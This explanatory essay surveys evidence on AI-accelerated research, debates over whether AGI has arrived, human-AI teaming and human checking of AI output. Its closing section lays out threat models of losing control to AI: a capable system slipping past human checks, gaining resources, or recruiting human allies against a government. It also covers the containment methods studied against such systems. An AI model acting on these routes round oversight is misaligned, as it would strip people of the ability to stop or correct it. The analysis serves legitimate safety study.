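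The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The table shows how the estimate depends on the analysis. Its figures come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
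| Anthropic's models, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Outsiders cannot properly check the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

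METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, but it thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. New training methods can have a large effect. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress was two to three times faster among reasoning models than among other models. Reasoning models first appeared well before October 2025, so they can't fully explain METR's result, but their faster progress shows that the pace can jump without AI doing the research.

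Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project conclude from METR's figures that AI now multiplies the pace of progress by 1.7, and this estimate was the main reason they shortened their forecasts. A simple calculation gives the same number if the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. The pace would then have been 1.2 without AI, and 2 ÷ 1.2 is about 1.7. With the same 80% share, METR's low figure of 1.3 would give a multiplier of about 1.2, and its high figure of 3 would give about 2.1.

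Lifland and colleagues stress that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Research also requires computing power, so researchers who work faster may still have to wait for their experiments to run.

### Faster research with unreliable workers

Anthropic's faster progress is consistent with Epoch's finding that no model can do its employees' tasks. An AI can save time without meeting an employer's standard if people can correct its work faster than they could do the work themselves. Suppose an analysis takes a researcher ten hours. With AI, she spends one hour giving instructions, two checking the output and two fixing it. She finishes in half the time, even though she could not have used the output without fixing it.

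A small METR experiment measured how much a better model helps people who stay in charge of the work. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task. Because everyone used AI, it does not show how much faster people are with AI than without it.

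AI research also suits current systems better than much freelance work does. A researcher can try many versions of a program or model, measure which runs faster or scores higher, and keep the best, whereas a freelancer's client usually expects one finished product. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it does not show that progress on open-ended work has also doubled. The rise on the Remote Labor Index is better evidence that AI is improving at open-ended work, because people judge its projects as a client would.

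People still do essential parts of AI research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". In a separate evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. If models become good enough that nobody has to check their work, the gain could be much larger than today's. The researcher in the example would need only the hour for instructions, and her speed-up would rise from 2 to 10.

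## Whether today's uneven systems are generally intelligent

AI systems can now help prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, but Epoch AI would still reject or revise the reports they write. Whether such systems are generally intelligent depends partly on how much their weaknesses count against them. Early in 2026, four researchers argued that these weaknesses matter little and that AGI already exists.

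### The argument that AGI already exists

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, answer yes. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Their argument comes down to four premises:

1. General intelligence comes in degrees. A system has it if it performs well enough in enough domains, and clear cases show roughly how much is enough. A person has it, for example, and a pocket calculator does not.
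2. No individual human knows everything, masters every field or avoids all mistakes, so a machine does not have to either.
3. People attribute general intelligence to one another on the basis of behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head, and they should judge machines in the same way.
4. Current language models behave in ways that would lead us to credit a person with general intelligence.

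The evidence for the fourth premise comes in three tiers, as Johnson explained for the University of California. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary discovery. Chen and colleagues think models have reached the first two tiers, and they don't require the third because few people reach it.

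### Is the definition fair?

In the discussion of *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Daniel Story noticed a shift in Chen and colleagues' argument. They define general intelligence by what humans can do, which includes controlling a body. But when critics object that models have no body, Chen and colleagues call the objection biased towards humans. They reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. These examples don't remove the inconsistency, but excluding physical tasks from the start, as Morris and colleagues do, would resolve it.

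The philosopher Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects that the definition is circular because "cognitive tasks" usually means tasks that require intelligence. Feser also argues that a list of abilities such as mathematics and language cannot distinguish real intelligence from a good imitation, just as defining gold as a yellowish metal would not exclude pyrite.

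Chen and colleagues hold that we can recognise clear cases of general intelligence without knowing its exact boundaries. Many vague words work this way. Someone with no hair, for example, is bald wherever one draws the line. But this supports their argument only if current models are as clear a case as an ordinary adult, which the critics deny.

### Abilities that nearly everyone has

The second premise is true, but it overlooks abilities that almost all people share. Will Conner, another participant at Daily Nous, suggests that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. Chen and colleagues concede that models do not set their own goals, but reply that intelligence does not require this. They compare models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked.

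In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a thread on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one commenter argues that nobody has specified the task in an open-ended situation, so someone has to work out what is worth doing. If that is always the user, the commenter says, then part of the generality belongs to the user. Another commenter replies that models lack goals of their own largely because companies want them to be predictable, and that researchers have built agents that set their own goals.

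The comparison with the oracle works well for answering questions but less well for doing a job. Even when Epoch gave models a research goal, they struggled to identify the most important findings, which takes some of the same judgement as choosing a goal.

Chen and colleagues also argue that slow learning can produce great skill. Children learn concepts from far fewer examples than models do, but a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who needed a single year. Slow learning during training doesn't help a model that needs a new skill after training has ended, unless the model can pick up the skill from its notes or instructions.

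Others object to using an individual as the standard. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, argue that human intelligence is collective, since even the best scientists depend on shared language, methods and institutions. They also say that AI systems process information in isolation, which is no longer true of systems like the 10,000 agents behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. It still matters, though, whether AI is compared with an individual or a group.

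### Whether behaviour is enough

The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the third premise with an old thought experiment about a machine that looks up its replies in a table, which holds a sensible reply to everything anyone could type. The machine would behave intelligently, but Maudlin thinks only the people who wrote the table would be intelligent.

He still accepts behaviour as evidence. We can normally tell at a glance that the fruit in a shop grew on a plant, but not if we know that someone has been making convincing imitations. Similarly, good answers are strong evidence of intelligence in an unaided person but weaker evidence in a machine with a completely different origin.

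Nobody could build the table, because there are about 10^143 ways to fill 100 characters with letters and spaces and only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin thinks this doesn't matter, because the example only has to show that an unintelligent system could in principle perform well. The example does show that behaviour cannot guarantee intelligence, but it gives little reason to think that a system small enough to exist could solve new problems without working anything out. Even the table could supply a proof of the Riemann hypothesis only if the people who wrote it already had one.

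Vannacci (2026) argues in a letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, that people and models are not comparable black boxes. We don't fully understand how human minds work, but engineers know that a model predicts tokens, and he thinks this explains its behaviour without appealing to intelligence. Leon Bergen, one of the four *Nature* authors, told Johnson that researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Bergen seems right. Knowing that training rewards correct predictions does not explain how a model finds a step in a proof, just as knowing that evolution favoured survival does not explain how a mathematician finds one.

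Feser thinks that no performance could be enough to show that a computer is intelligent, because computers respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. On his view, a better model is only a better trick, like a stage magician's. Chen and colleagues hold that intelligence depends on what a system can do, whatever it is made of. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces this position to functionalism, a theory of mind that has influenced AI since Alan Turing. One of Feser's readers asked whether his view implies that there is any task a computer will never do. If it doesn't, no test could be evidence for or against it.

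### Whether models really show the behaviour

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, dispute the fourth premise. They argue that benchmarks isolate narrow skills, that companies train models on similar material, and that performance falls when conditions change even modestly. They also cite a study in which people and models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. People and models often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people frequently withheld judgement while models tended to answer confidently.

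Critics complain that models invent facts, and Chen and colleagues reply that people also have false memories and state them with confidence. A participant at Daily Nous answered that a professor can say roughly what the limits of her knowledge are, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. This difference matters in practice because a client can plan around weaknesses that a worker admits.

Some of the critics' evidence is now out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that models' proofs of open problems mainly recombined existing techniques, and a commenter at Leiter Reports saw no reason to expect original proofs from models. The proofs of autumn 2026 are hard to reconcile with the commenter's claim, even allowing for human help. The complaint about reliability has held up better, as Epoch's tests show.

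The evidence for the fourth premise also comes from several different systems. GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in which judges took it for the human 73% of the time, while an enhanced version of Google's Gemini reached gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad. A model with only one of these achievements may lack the ordinary abilities that a person with the same achievement would have.

### What makes a profile uneven

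A system has an uneven profile if it is much better at some abilities than at others, judged by the pattern usual in people. Such profiles have different causes:

- A system may lack a component. GPT-5, for example, had no way to keep memories between sessions.
- Two components may work together badly. Participants at Leiter Reports discussed a test in which models had to draw a possum and label parts of its body. The possums were good, but the labels were close to random, with "ear" pointing to a foot. One participant blamed the way developers had attached image software to language models and expected a fix within one to three years.
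- The training data may leave something out. The blog's owner, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter, says models decide cases more like law students than judges. Judges are sometimes influenced by policy or politics but leave this out of their written opinions, so a model that learns from those opinions never sees it.

Better engineering could remove the first two weaknesses without making the model any better at reasoning. Even a very capable system might still have the third, unless it had another way to learn how judges decide.

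People who agree on where today's systems fall short can still disagree about whether those systems are AGI. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, says that AGI has arrived in a "jagged" and "operational" sense, meaning uneven but expert-level competence across many cognitive tasks. *Turing cycles*, a blog post on the *Nature* commentary, calls human-level intelligence a tangle of related abilities and concludes that models have it in one sense and lack it in another.

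Unevenness also weakens the inference from behaviour, because a tester has to check a machine separately for abilities that come together in people.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that placing AI on a scale from below human level to above it is a mistake. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many kinds of goal and environment and no neutral way to weight them, so one reasonable formula might give a system a general intelligence of 3.56 while an equally plausible one might give a very different result.

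They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". The more a mind differs from ours, the stranger it is, so an octopus is stranger than a dog, and AI is stranger than either. A strange intelligence can be brilliant in one area and make mistakes in another that hardly any person would make. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, and like her they doubt that AI will become broadly humanlike before it surpasses us.

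A bizarre mistake is poor evidence against general intelligence. An image classifier may confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle after someone alters the picture in ways people cannot see. Later experiments found that these programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the data, though critics had taken such errors as proof that they understand nothing. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody thinks these show a lack of general intelligence. Likewise, a high IQ score is poor evidence that a machine has other abilities.

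This is a good argument against drawing conclusions from single failures, but not from repeated failures of the same kind. An agent that forgot its instructions in hundreds of unrelated jobs would have a serious limitation, however strange its intelligence.

The case against a single scale also has a limit, because the choice of weights affects the ranking only while people and machines are each better at something. That is true today, but a system that surpassed people at everything would rank higher under any set of weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a system is much less likely than one with mixed strengths, as long as machines and brains have different designs.

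They say that a single scale loses more information the more weakly abilities are correlated. Researchers can measure those correlations.

### The general factor in people and in models

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists usually measure this pattern with the first principal component, the weighted total of test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. It captures 40% to 60% of the variation on a typical set of tests, compared with little more than 20% for five unrelated tests given to a large sample. Psychologists call the common element the general factor, or *g*. They disagree about whether it is a real cause, such as the efficiency of the brain, or only a useful summary.

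In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied the method to AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. He collected published scores for 39 models and 14 benchmarks from February 2019 to December 2025, though 58% of the possible scores were missing. The main analysis used the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

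The first component captured 90% of the variation, far more than in people, partly because newer models are better at everything. When Krakauer removed each benchmark's trend over time, the figure fell to 77%. An earlier study of 591 models had found about 66%.

He then divided the models by release date and used the four benchmarks with the most complete results.

| Period | Models | Variation captured by the first component |
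|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that the general factor peaked when every company was building larger models, and weakened when some began to specialise in reasoning, which is the "fall" in his title. He acknowledges that the last period has too few models to confirm this. With only four models, even completely unrelated scores on four benchmarks would typically give a first component that explains around 60% of the variance. When he added the models one at a time and kept the earlier ones in the analysis, the figure stayed above 90% throughout.

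Krakauer also looked at what remained after removing the general factor. Competition mathematics was still positively correlated with graduate science, and school mathematics with programming, but most of the other correlations were negative. He takes this as evidence of specialisation beneath the general factor. However, much of the negative correlation is a result of the arithmetic. Subtracting a nearly equally weighted average from five scores leaves remainders that add up to about zero, so when some are high, others have to be low. This alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25, and he found −0.24. The pairs that stayed positive are better evidence of specialisation than the negative average.

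A strong general factor among models means that a model that beats other models on one of these benchmarks usually beats them on the rest. It doesn't mean that any model is generally intelligent by human standards, because the method cannot detect a weakness that all models share. If every model scored zero for remembering last week's conversation, the scores on that test would not vary and so could not correlate with scores on other tests. A single scale therefore works fairly well for ranking models against one another on tests like these, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that it works badly for comparing models with people.

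### The announcements of September 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was not unreasonable to feel the AGI era had begun. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). In an interview he went further, saying "I do think we're there". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then said "AGI has arrived".

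Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. OpenAI, which sells the model, and Nvidia, which sells the chips, both gain from the excitement, but that does not make their claim false.

The AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, and found that none of them is generally accepted. Its table relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers cannot explain. A newer model would probably do at least as well in conversation, so the missing Turing result matters little. Assumptions are riskier for tests of physical skill, such as the Coffee Test, in which a robot makes coffee in an unfamiliar home. The review therefore neither confirms nor refutes the claim.

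AI researchers were divided too. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who dates AGI to the first language models, told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it can attempt an open-ended range of other tasks. People can lose their language through brain damage and still play chess, but he says models have no clear division between language and reasoning. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, his 2023 Noema essay with Peter Norvig, compares language models to ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was far slower and less reliable than later machines, but it was already general.

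Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, says a truly intelligent system would not have to consume the whole internet. He describes one that is more compact than a person, has read far less and reasons much better. People would also fail this standard, so his objection is closer to a denial that superintelligence has arrived.

Ben Goertzel says that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first remark presumably refers to his own work, because no individual could match Astra on Humanity's Last Exam. Gary Marcus answered Huang by pointing to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had proposed as a test.

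### Which disagreements are about facts

One way to sort these disputes is to ask whether the two sides would still expect different things to happen if nobody could use the words "AGI" or "intelligence".

Agüera y Arcas and Bach both know that models accept almost any request and that they needed an enormous amount of text to be able to do so. They disagree mainly about which of these facts should decide whether a model is called "general". Whether bodily skills count, and whether to compare a machine with a person or a whole society, are also mainly questions of definition.

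Marcus and Chen would still disagree, because Marcus expects models to fail when a task differs modestly from what they have practised, while Chen sees flexible, general competence. Testing models on new tasks can show who is closer to the truth, and the answer may differ from model to model. Whether the general factor is really weakening and how soon developers will fix particular gaps are also factual questions. Whether Goertzel is right about creativity would become a factual question if he specified what a creative system would produce. A new mathematical proof might satisfy some people, but the strongest examples so far come from an unreleased model or from work that humans steered.

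Feser's dispute with the *Nature* article belongs in neither group because it is about the nature of minds. The two sides could agree about the result of every future test and still disagree about whether the machine understood anything. The answer may matter for how people ought to treat machines, but an employer deciding whether to use a system, or a government worried about what it could do, does not have to settle the question first.

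## Whether human judgement still adds anything

An employer who uses an AI system still has to decide what work to leave to people. A common answer is judgement, but that word covers three activities. When a city considers a new tram line, for example, someone has to estimate how many passengers it would carry, someone has to check that estimate, and someone has to decide whether shorter journeys are worth losing part of a park. A machine could become better than people at estimating but not at checking, and neither skill would give it the right to decide about the park. Margondai and colleagues note that people often confuse checking with setting goals, although only checking is clearly a skill that fades without practice.

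### Helping the person and helping the machine

When a person and an AI make an estimate together, the result can be better than the person's own and still worse than the AI's. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, express the difference in two formulas, where P is performance, H the human and A the AI:

augmentation = P(H + A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H + A) − the larger of P(H) and P(A)

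Positive augmentation means that the AI helps the person. Positive synergy means that the two together beat whichever of them is better alone.

In a trial that Margondai and colleagues describe, physicians using GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Augmentation, the team's gain over physicians alone, was 2 points, which could be chance. Synergy, the team's gain over the better of the two working alone, was −16 points. An ideal team could never do worse than the AI alone, because the person could accept its answers, but real people don't know when to do that.

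### Human-computer teams in chess

Chess players have been working with computers for longer than almost anyone else. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov wondered whether a person and a computer would play better as partners. In 1998 he played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a chess program. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. He wrote in The New York Review of Books in 2010 that the programs had removed his advantage in calculation. In 2005, two amateurs using three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, although several grandmasters had also entered with computers. Kasparov attributed the win to the amateurs' skill in directing their computers.

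These "freestyle" tournaments became the standard example of people and machines achieving more together, but the evidence from the games is less clear. The University at Buffalo paper *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 team performances from 2005 to 2008 with about as many by computers alone, using a later chess engine to evaluate the moves. Of the 100 performances that agreed most often with the engine's choice of move, 85 were by teams. But computers did slightly better when performances were ranked by the average size of their errors.

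Any advantage the teams had did not last. In a large freestyle tournament in 2017, an engine playing alone came first and the best human-computer team came third. Much of the human's job had been choosing between programs that recommended different moves, and by 2024 a program was doing that too, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024).

Ciancarini and Pareschi explain that a person can become a liability once the machine is much stronger, because the person then has far more chances to spoil its choices than to improve them. Suppose an engine picks the best move 99 times out of 100. A player who corrects half of its errors but wrongly overrides 2% of its good moves will remove half an error per 100 moves and add about two.

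People may still contribute in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a discussion on LessWrong, quotes Jon Edwards, then world champion, who thinks that computers plan badly. In one game he spent 38 moves forcing his opponent to advance a pawn, a plan he believes no computer would have found, but the game was a draw. A participant in the discussion pointed out that Edwards won only two games in the championship final, one because his opponent entered the wrong move and the other because his opponent withdrew. A match between Edwards and an ordinary engine operated by a novice, which someone in the discussion suggested, would be more informative.

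### What hundreds of experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23).

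The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the team outperformed both people and the AI working alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The table gives two cases from the analysis, followed by the GPT-4 trial.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
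| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnosis (median score) | 74% | 92% | 76% |

The bird and hotel experiments had the same design and equally accurate AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that only people who are good at a task can tell when to trust themselves over the AI. This ability matters because a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they examined.

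Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, such as programs that sort images into categories. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), so the average person with AI would outperform about 70% of people without it. Teams also again did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35). This gap looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so it does not show that teams are getting worse.

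Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so the evidence on synergy is much thinner than the total suggests. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the systems tested are weaker than today's. AI agents selected and read the papers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 at each stage.

Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task than when they did not divide it. This compares separate experiments, so other differences between them could explain the result. The result does fit the explanation for the losses, because a person with a separate job has fewer chances to overrule a better answer from the AI.

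### Cases where a person helped

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared three ways of deciding how much stock to order. In all three, a conventional algorithm made a recommendation. The final decision was then made by a person, by a language model, or by a person who had also seen the language model's advice. Across three test scenarios, people with the model's advice scored 0.534 on average, about 10% more than the 0.484 for the better of the other two arrangements. Differences between participants are unlikely to explain the gain, but three scenarios are too few to show that it would hold for most businesses.

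*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) also found a benefit, as GPT-4o did better with a person than by itself. People working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly. With GPT-4o's help, they improved even on questions that it could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers. However, GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and a current one might make far fewer mistakes for a person to correct.

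People sometimes answer correctly where an AI is wrong, but those cases are hard to identify. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tested rules for deciding, item by item, whether to use a person's answer or the AI's. On one 717-item dataset, unaided people were right 46.1% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model 53.4%. The best rule tested also scored 53.4%, no better than using Sonnet alone. A perfect rule, which always chose the right answer when either the person or the AI had it, would have scored 70.4%.

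### Why checking can be easier than doing

Someone who is worse than a machine at finding answers may still be able to check them. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 works, without trusting whoever found the numbers or knowing how they did it.

A computer-checked proof works in the same way on a much larger scale. The proof is a long series of steps in a formal language, and a program tests each step against fixed rules of logic. If every step passes, the theorem follows, however strange the method and whoever wrote it. Mathematicians could therefore accept the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. They still had to judge whether the formal statement meant what they intended, but that statement is far shorter than the proof.

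A reliable check also makes an unreliable worker useful. Suppose an AI produces a good solution 10% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of the good solutions. The table shows how much the AI's usefulness depends on how many bad solutions the checker also accepts.

| Bad solutions that the checker accepts | Share of accepted solutions that are good |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 20% | 33% |

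An AI that can keep trying until a solution passes a perfect check will end up with a correct one. Two-thirds of the solutions accepted by the worst checker in the table are bad, and more attempts only produce more accepted solutions in the same proportion.

### Where no quick check exists

Checking a strategy or a policy is much closer to the bottom row. If a central bank raises interest rates and inflation falls a year later, nobody can rerun the year with lower rates to find out whether the decision caused the fall. A country that avoids a war may have had a wise foreign policy or good luck. A laboratory that chooses one research programme over another may wait ten years for the result and never learn what the other would have found. Epoch AI found that models struggle to pick out the key results of their own research, which suggests that they are weak at this kind of choice too.

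People can still check parts of an AI's plan. An official reading an AI's proposal for a tram line can verify the arithmetic, look up the cited studies and find out whether similar lines attracted as many passengers as their planners predicted. These checks catch false statements, but they are much worse at catching important omissions, since noticing what is missing may take as much knowledge as writing a good proposal.

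People also mistake signs of quality, such as citations, for quality. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of cases correctly unaided and 82.6% with a language model. Supporting citations made physicians more willing to follow the model's advice whether or not it was right. Physicians who had been wrong adopted a correct recommendation 77% of the time when it came with a citation and 34% when it didn't, but physicians resisted incorrect recommendations only 35% of the time with a citation, compared with 92% without one.

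Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. The more experienced radiologists were also affected, but less.

Checking skills may also fade if people stop doing the work themselves. After some clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. This is weak evidence of lost skill, because the study covered only 19 doctors and the patients in the two periods differed. An organisation that relies on human checkers can measure their skill directly by planting known errors in the AI's work and counting how many they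 find, as Margondai and colleagues recommend.

Strategic advice is hard to check quickly whether it comes from a person or a machine, so this difficulty does not show that people are better at strategy. Voters and boards mostly judge human strategists' advice by track record and argument. Machines could build track records too, for instance by making thousands of predictions about policies whose effects become clear within a year. Such a record would be good evidence of their judgement on similar policies, but weaker evidence for decisions that come up once in a generation, where it may remain unclear whether the person or the machine has better judgement.

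### Who decides what is worth wanting

Even a perfect estimate of the tram line's effects would not settle whether the city should build it. Two residents could agree on the number of passengers, the cost and the number of trees lost, and still disagree about building it because one cares more about the park. The usual argument for leaving such choices to people is that skill at predicting consequences does not make anyone an authority on how much those consequences matter, and that the residents are the ones who will live with them.

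Genewein and colleagues make a related point about defining superintelligence as a system that human help cannot improve. Even if people could add no thinking to such a system, they would still have to use it to produce results they find useful and worthwhile. If this means only that a system needs people to tell it what they want, it may stop being true as systems get better at working that out for themselves. It is more likely to remain true as a claim that people's wants are the ones that count.

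Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, Catholic World News reported that month. He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. This concern does not depend on his religion, because if a machine orders a fatal strike that nobody had to approve, the victim's family may find no one who can answer for the decision.

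The most serious objection is that people are often bad judges of what they want. They choose in a hurry, misjudge how an outcome will feel and later regret their choice. A system that knew someone well might predict better than they could what they would want after learning the facts and thinking carefully. Suppose a patient has to choose between two treatments today, and a system can predict with 95% accuracy which one she would prefer after a month of reflection. If her own choice today would match that preference only 70% of the time, letting her decide seems to serve her worse than following the system's prediction.

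Being able to predict a person's choice does not give anyone else the authority to make it. A man who always knows how his wife will vote may not fill in her ballot. A patient can take a prediction of her choice as advice or reject it. Her authority to decide includes the right to change her mind, even in ways no one expected.

When a patient is unconscious, relatives or doctors often try to choose the treatment she would have chosen, and a better prediction of her wishes would help them. But their authority comes from the law or from her earlier instructions, not from their accuracy, so a stranger who could predict her wishes better than her family would not gain the right to decide. People could give a machine such authority over some of their choices, and this might often be sensible, as long as they could take it back.

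Keeping people choosing also has a practical benefit, because a system's predictions of considered preferences can only be tested against what people choose after they have thought. If the system made all the choices, there would be no new evidence of this kind, and its predictions could become outdated without anyone noticing. The system could also shape the preferences it was supposed to predict, for example by showing the patient only the facts that favour one treatment.

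None of this guarantees that people will continue to make the decisions, because the right to choose goals means little if they cannot stop a system that pursues different ones.

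## Whether humans could keep control

People control an AI system if they can stop it or change what it is doing when they disagree with it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines "loss of control" as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Some experts consider this implausible and others think it likely.

Control also comes in degrees. A shop whose AI orders the wrong stock has lost control of one purchase, but it can still switch the system off. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also distinguishes levels of control, and adds that people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates active loss, in which a system works against human control, from passive loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they no longer really make the decisions. The classic argument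 about superintelligence concerns active loss.

### From capability to loss of control

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A more capable system is better at getting the means to achieve its goals, such as money, allies and computing power.
2. A system that can out-plan every human could find a way round human checks.
3. Its goals may differ from ours.
4. Therefore, humans will keep control only if the system's makers built it to accept control.

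Good reached a similar conclusion in 1965, when he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote this passage in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. Gizmodo points out that people who quote Good usually drop this condition. They also leave out the opening claim of Good's paper, that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good was therefore recommending the machine on the condition that it be docile, but he did not explain how to make it docile, which it would have to be before anyone could trust its advice on keeping it under control.

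Bostrom later divided the possible methods into two kinds, which *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) summarises. Capability control limits what the system can do, for example by isolating it, running it on slow hardware or shutting it down if it becomes too dangerous. Motivation selection tries from the start to give it goals that serve human interests. The argument is that capability control will fail against a sufficiently capable system, so humans would have to rely entirely on motivation selection.

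### Capability is different from power

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, mainly disputes the first premise. They distinguish capability from power, which is the ability to change one's environment. A simple program that releases a bank's payments has much more power than a highly capable model on a computer with no outside connections. They also complain that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have made it hard to reason clearly about advanced AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

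Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and they expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

The distinction is sound, but capability is also one way of getting power. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, made this point in lectures in Toronto in November 2026, saying that an AI system working against a government could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people (Gibbs, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, 2026). The public might not know whether the AI or the government was causing the trouble. People also give AI systems power voluntarily, because a system that can place orders saves more time than one that has to ask for approval.

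Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also has a limited scope. They describe a world where AI is far more advanced than in 2025 but not superintelligent, since they consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They reject the idea of a sudden jump in capability and do not try to predict what would come after that world. Their essay therefore gives reasons to doubt that superintelligence will appear soon, but does not show that people could control it.

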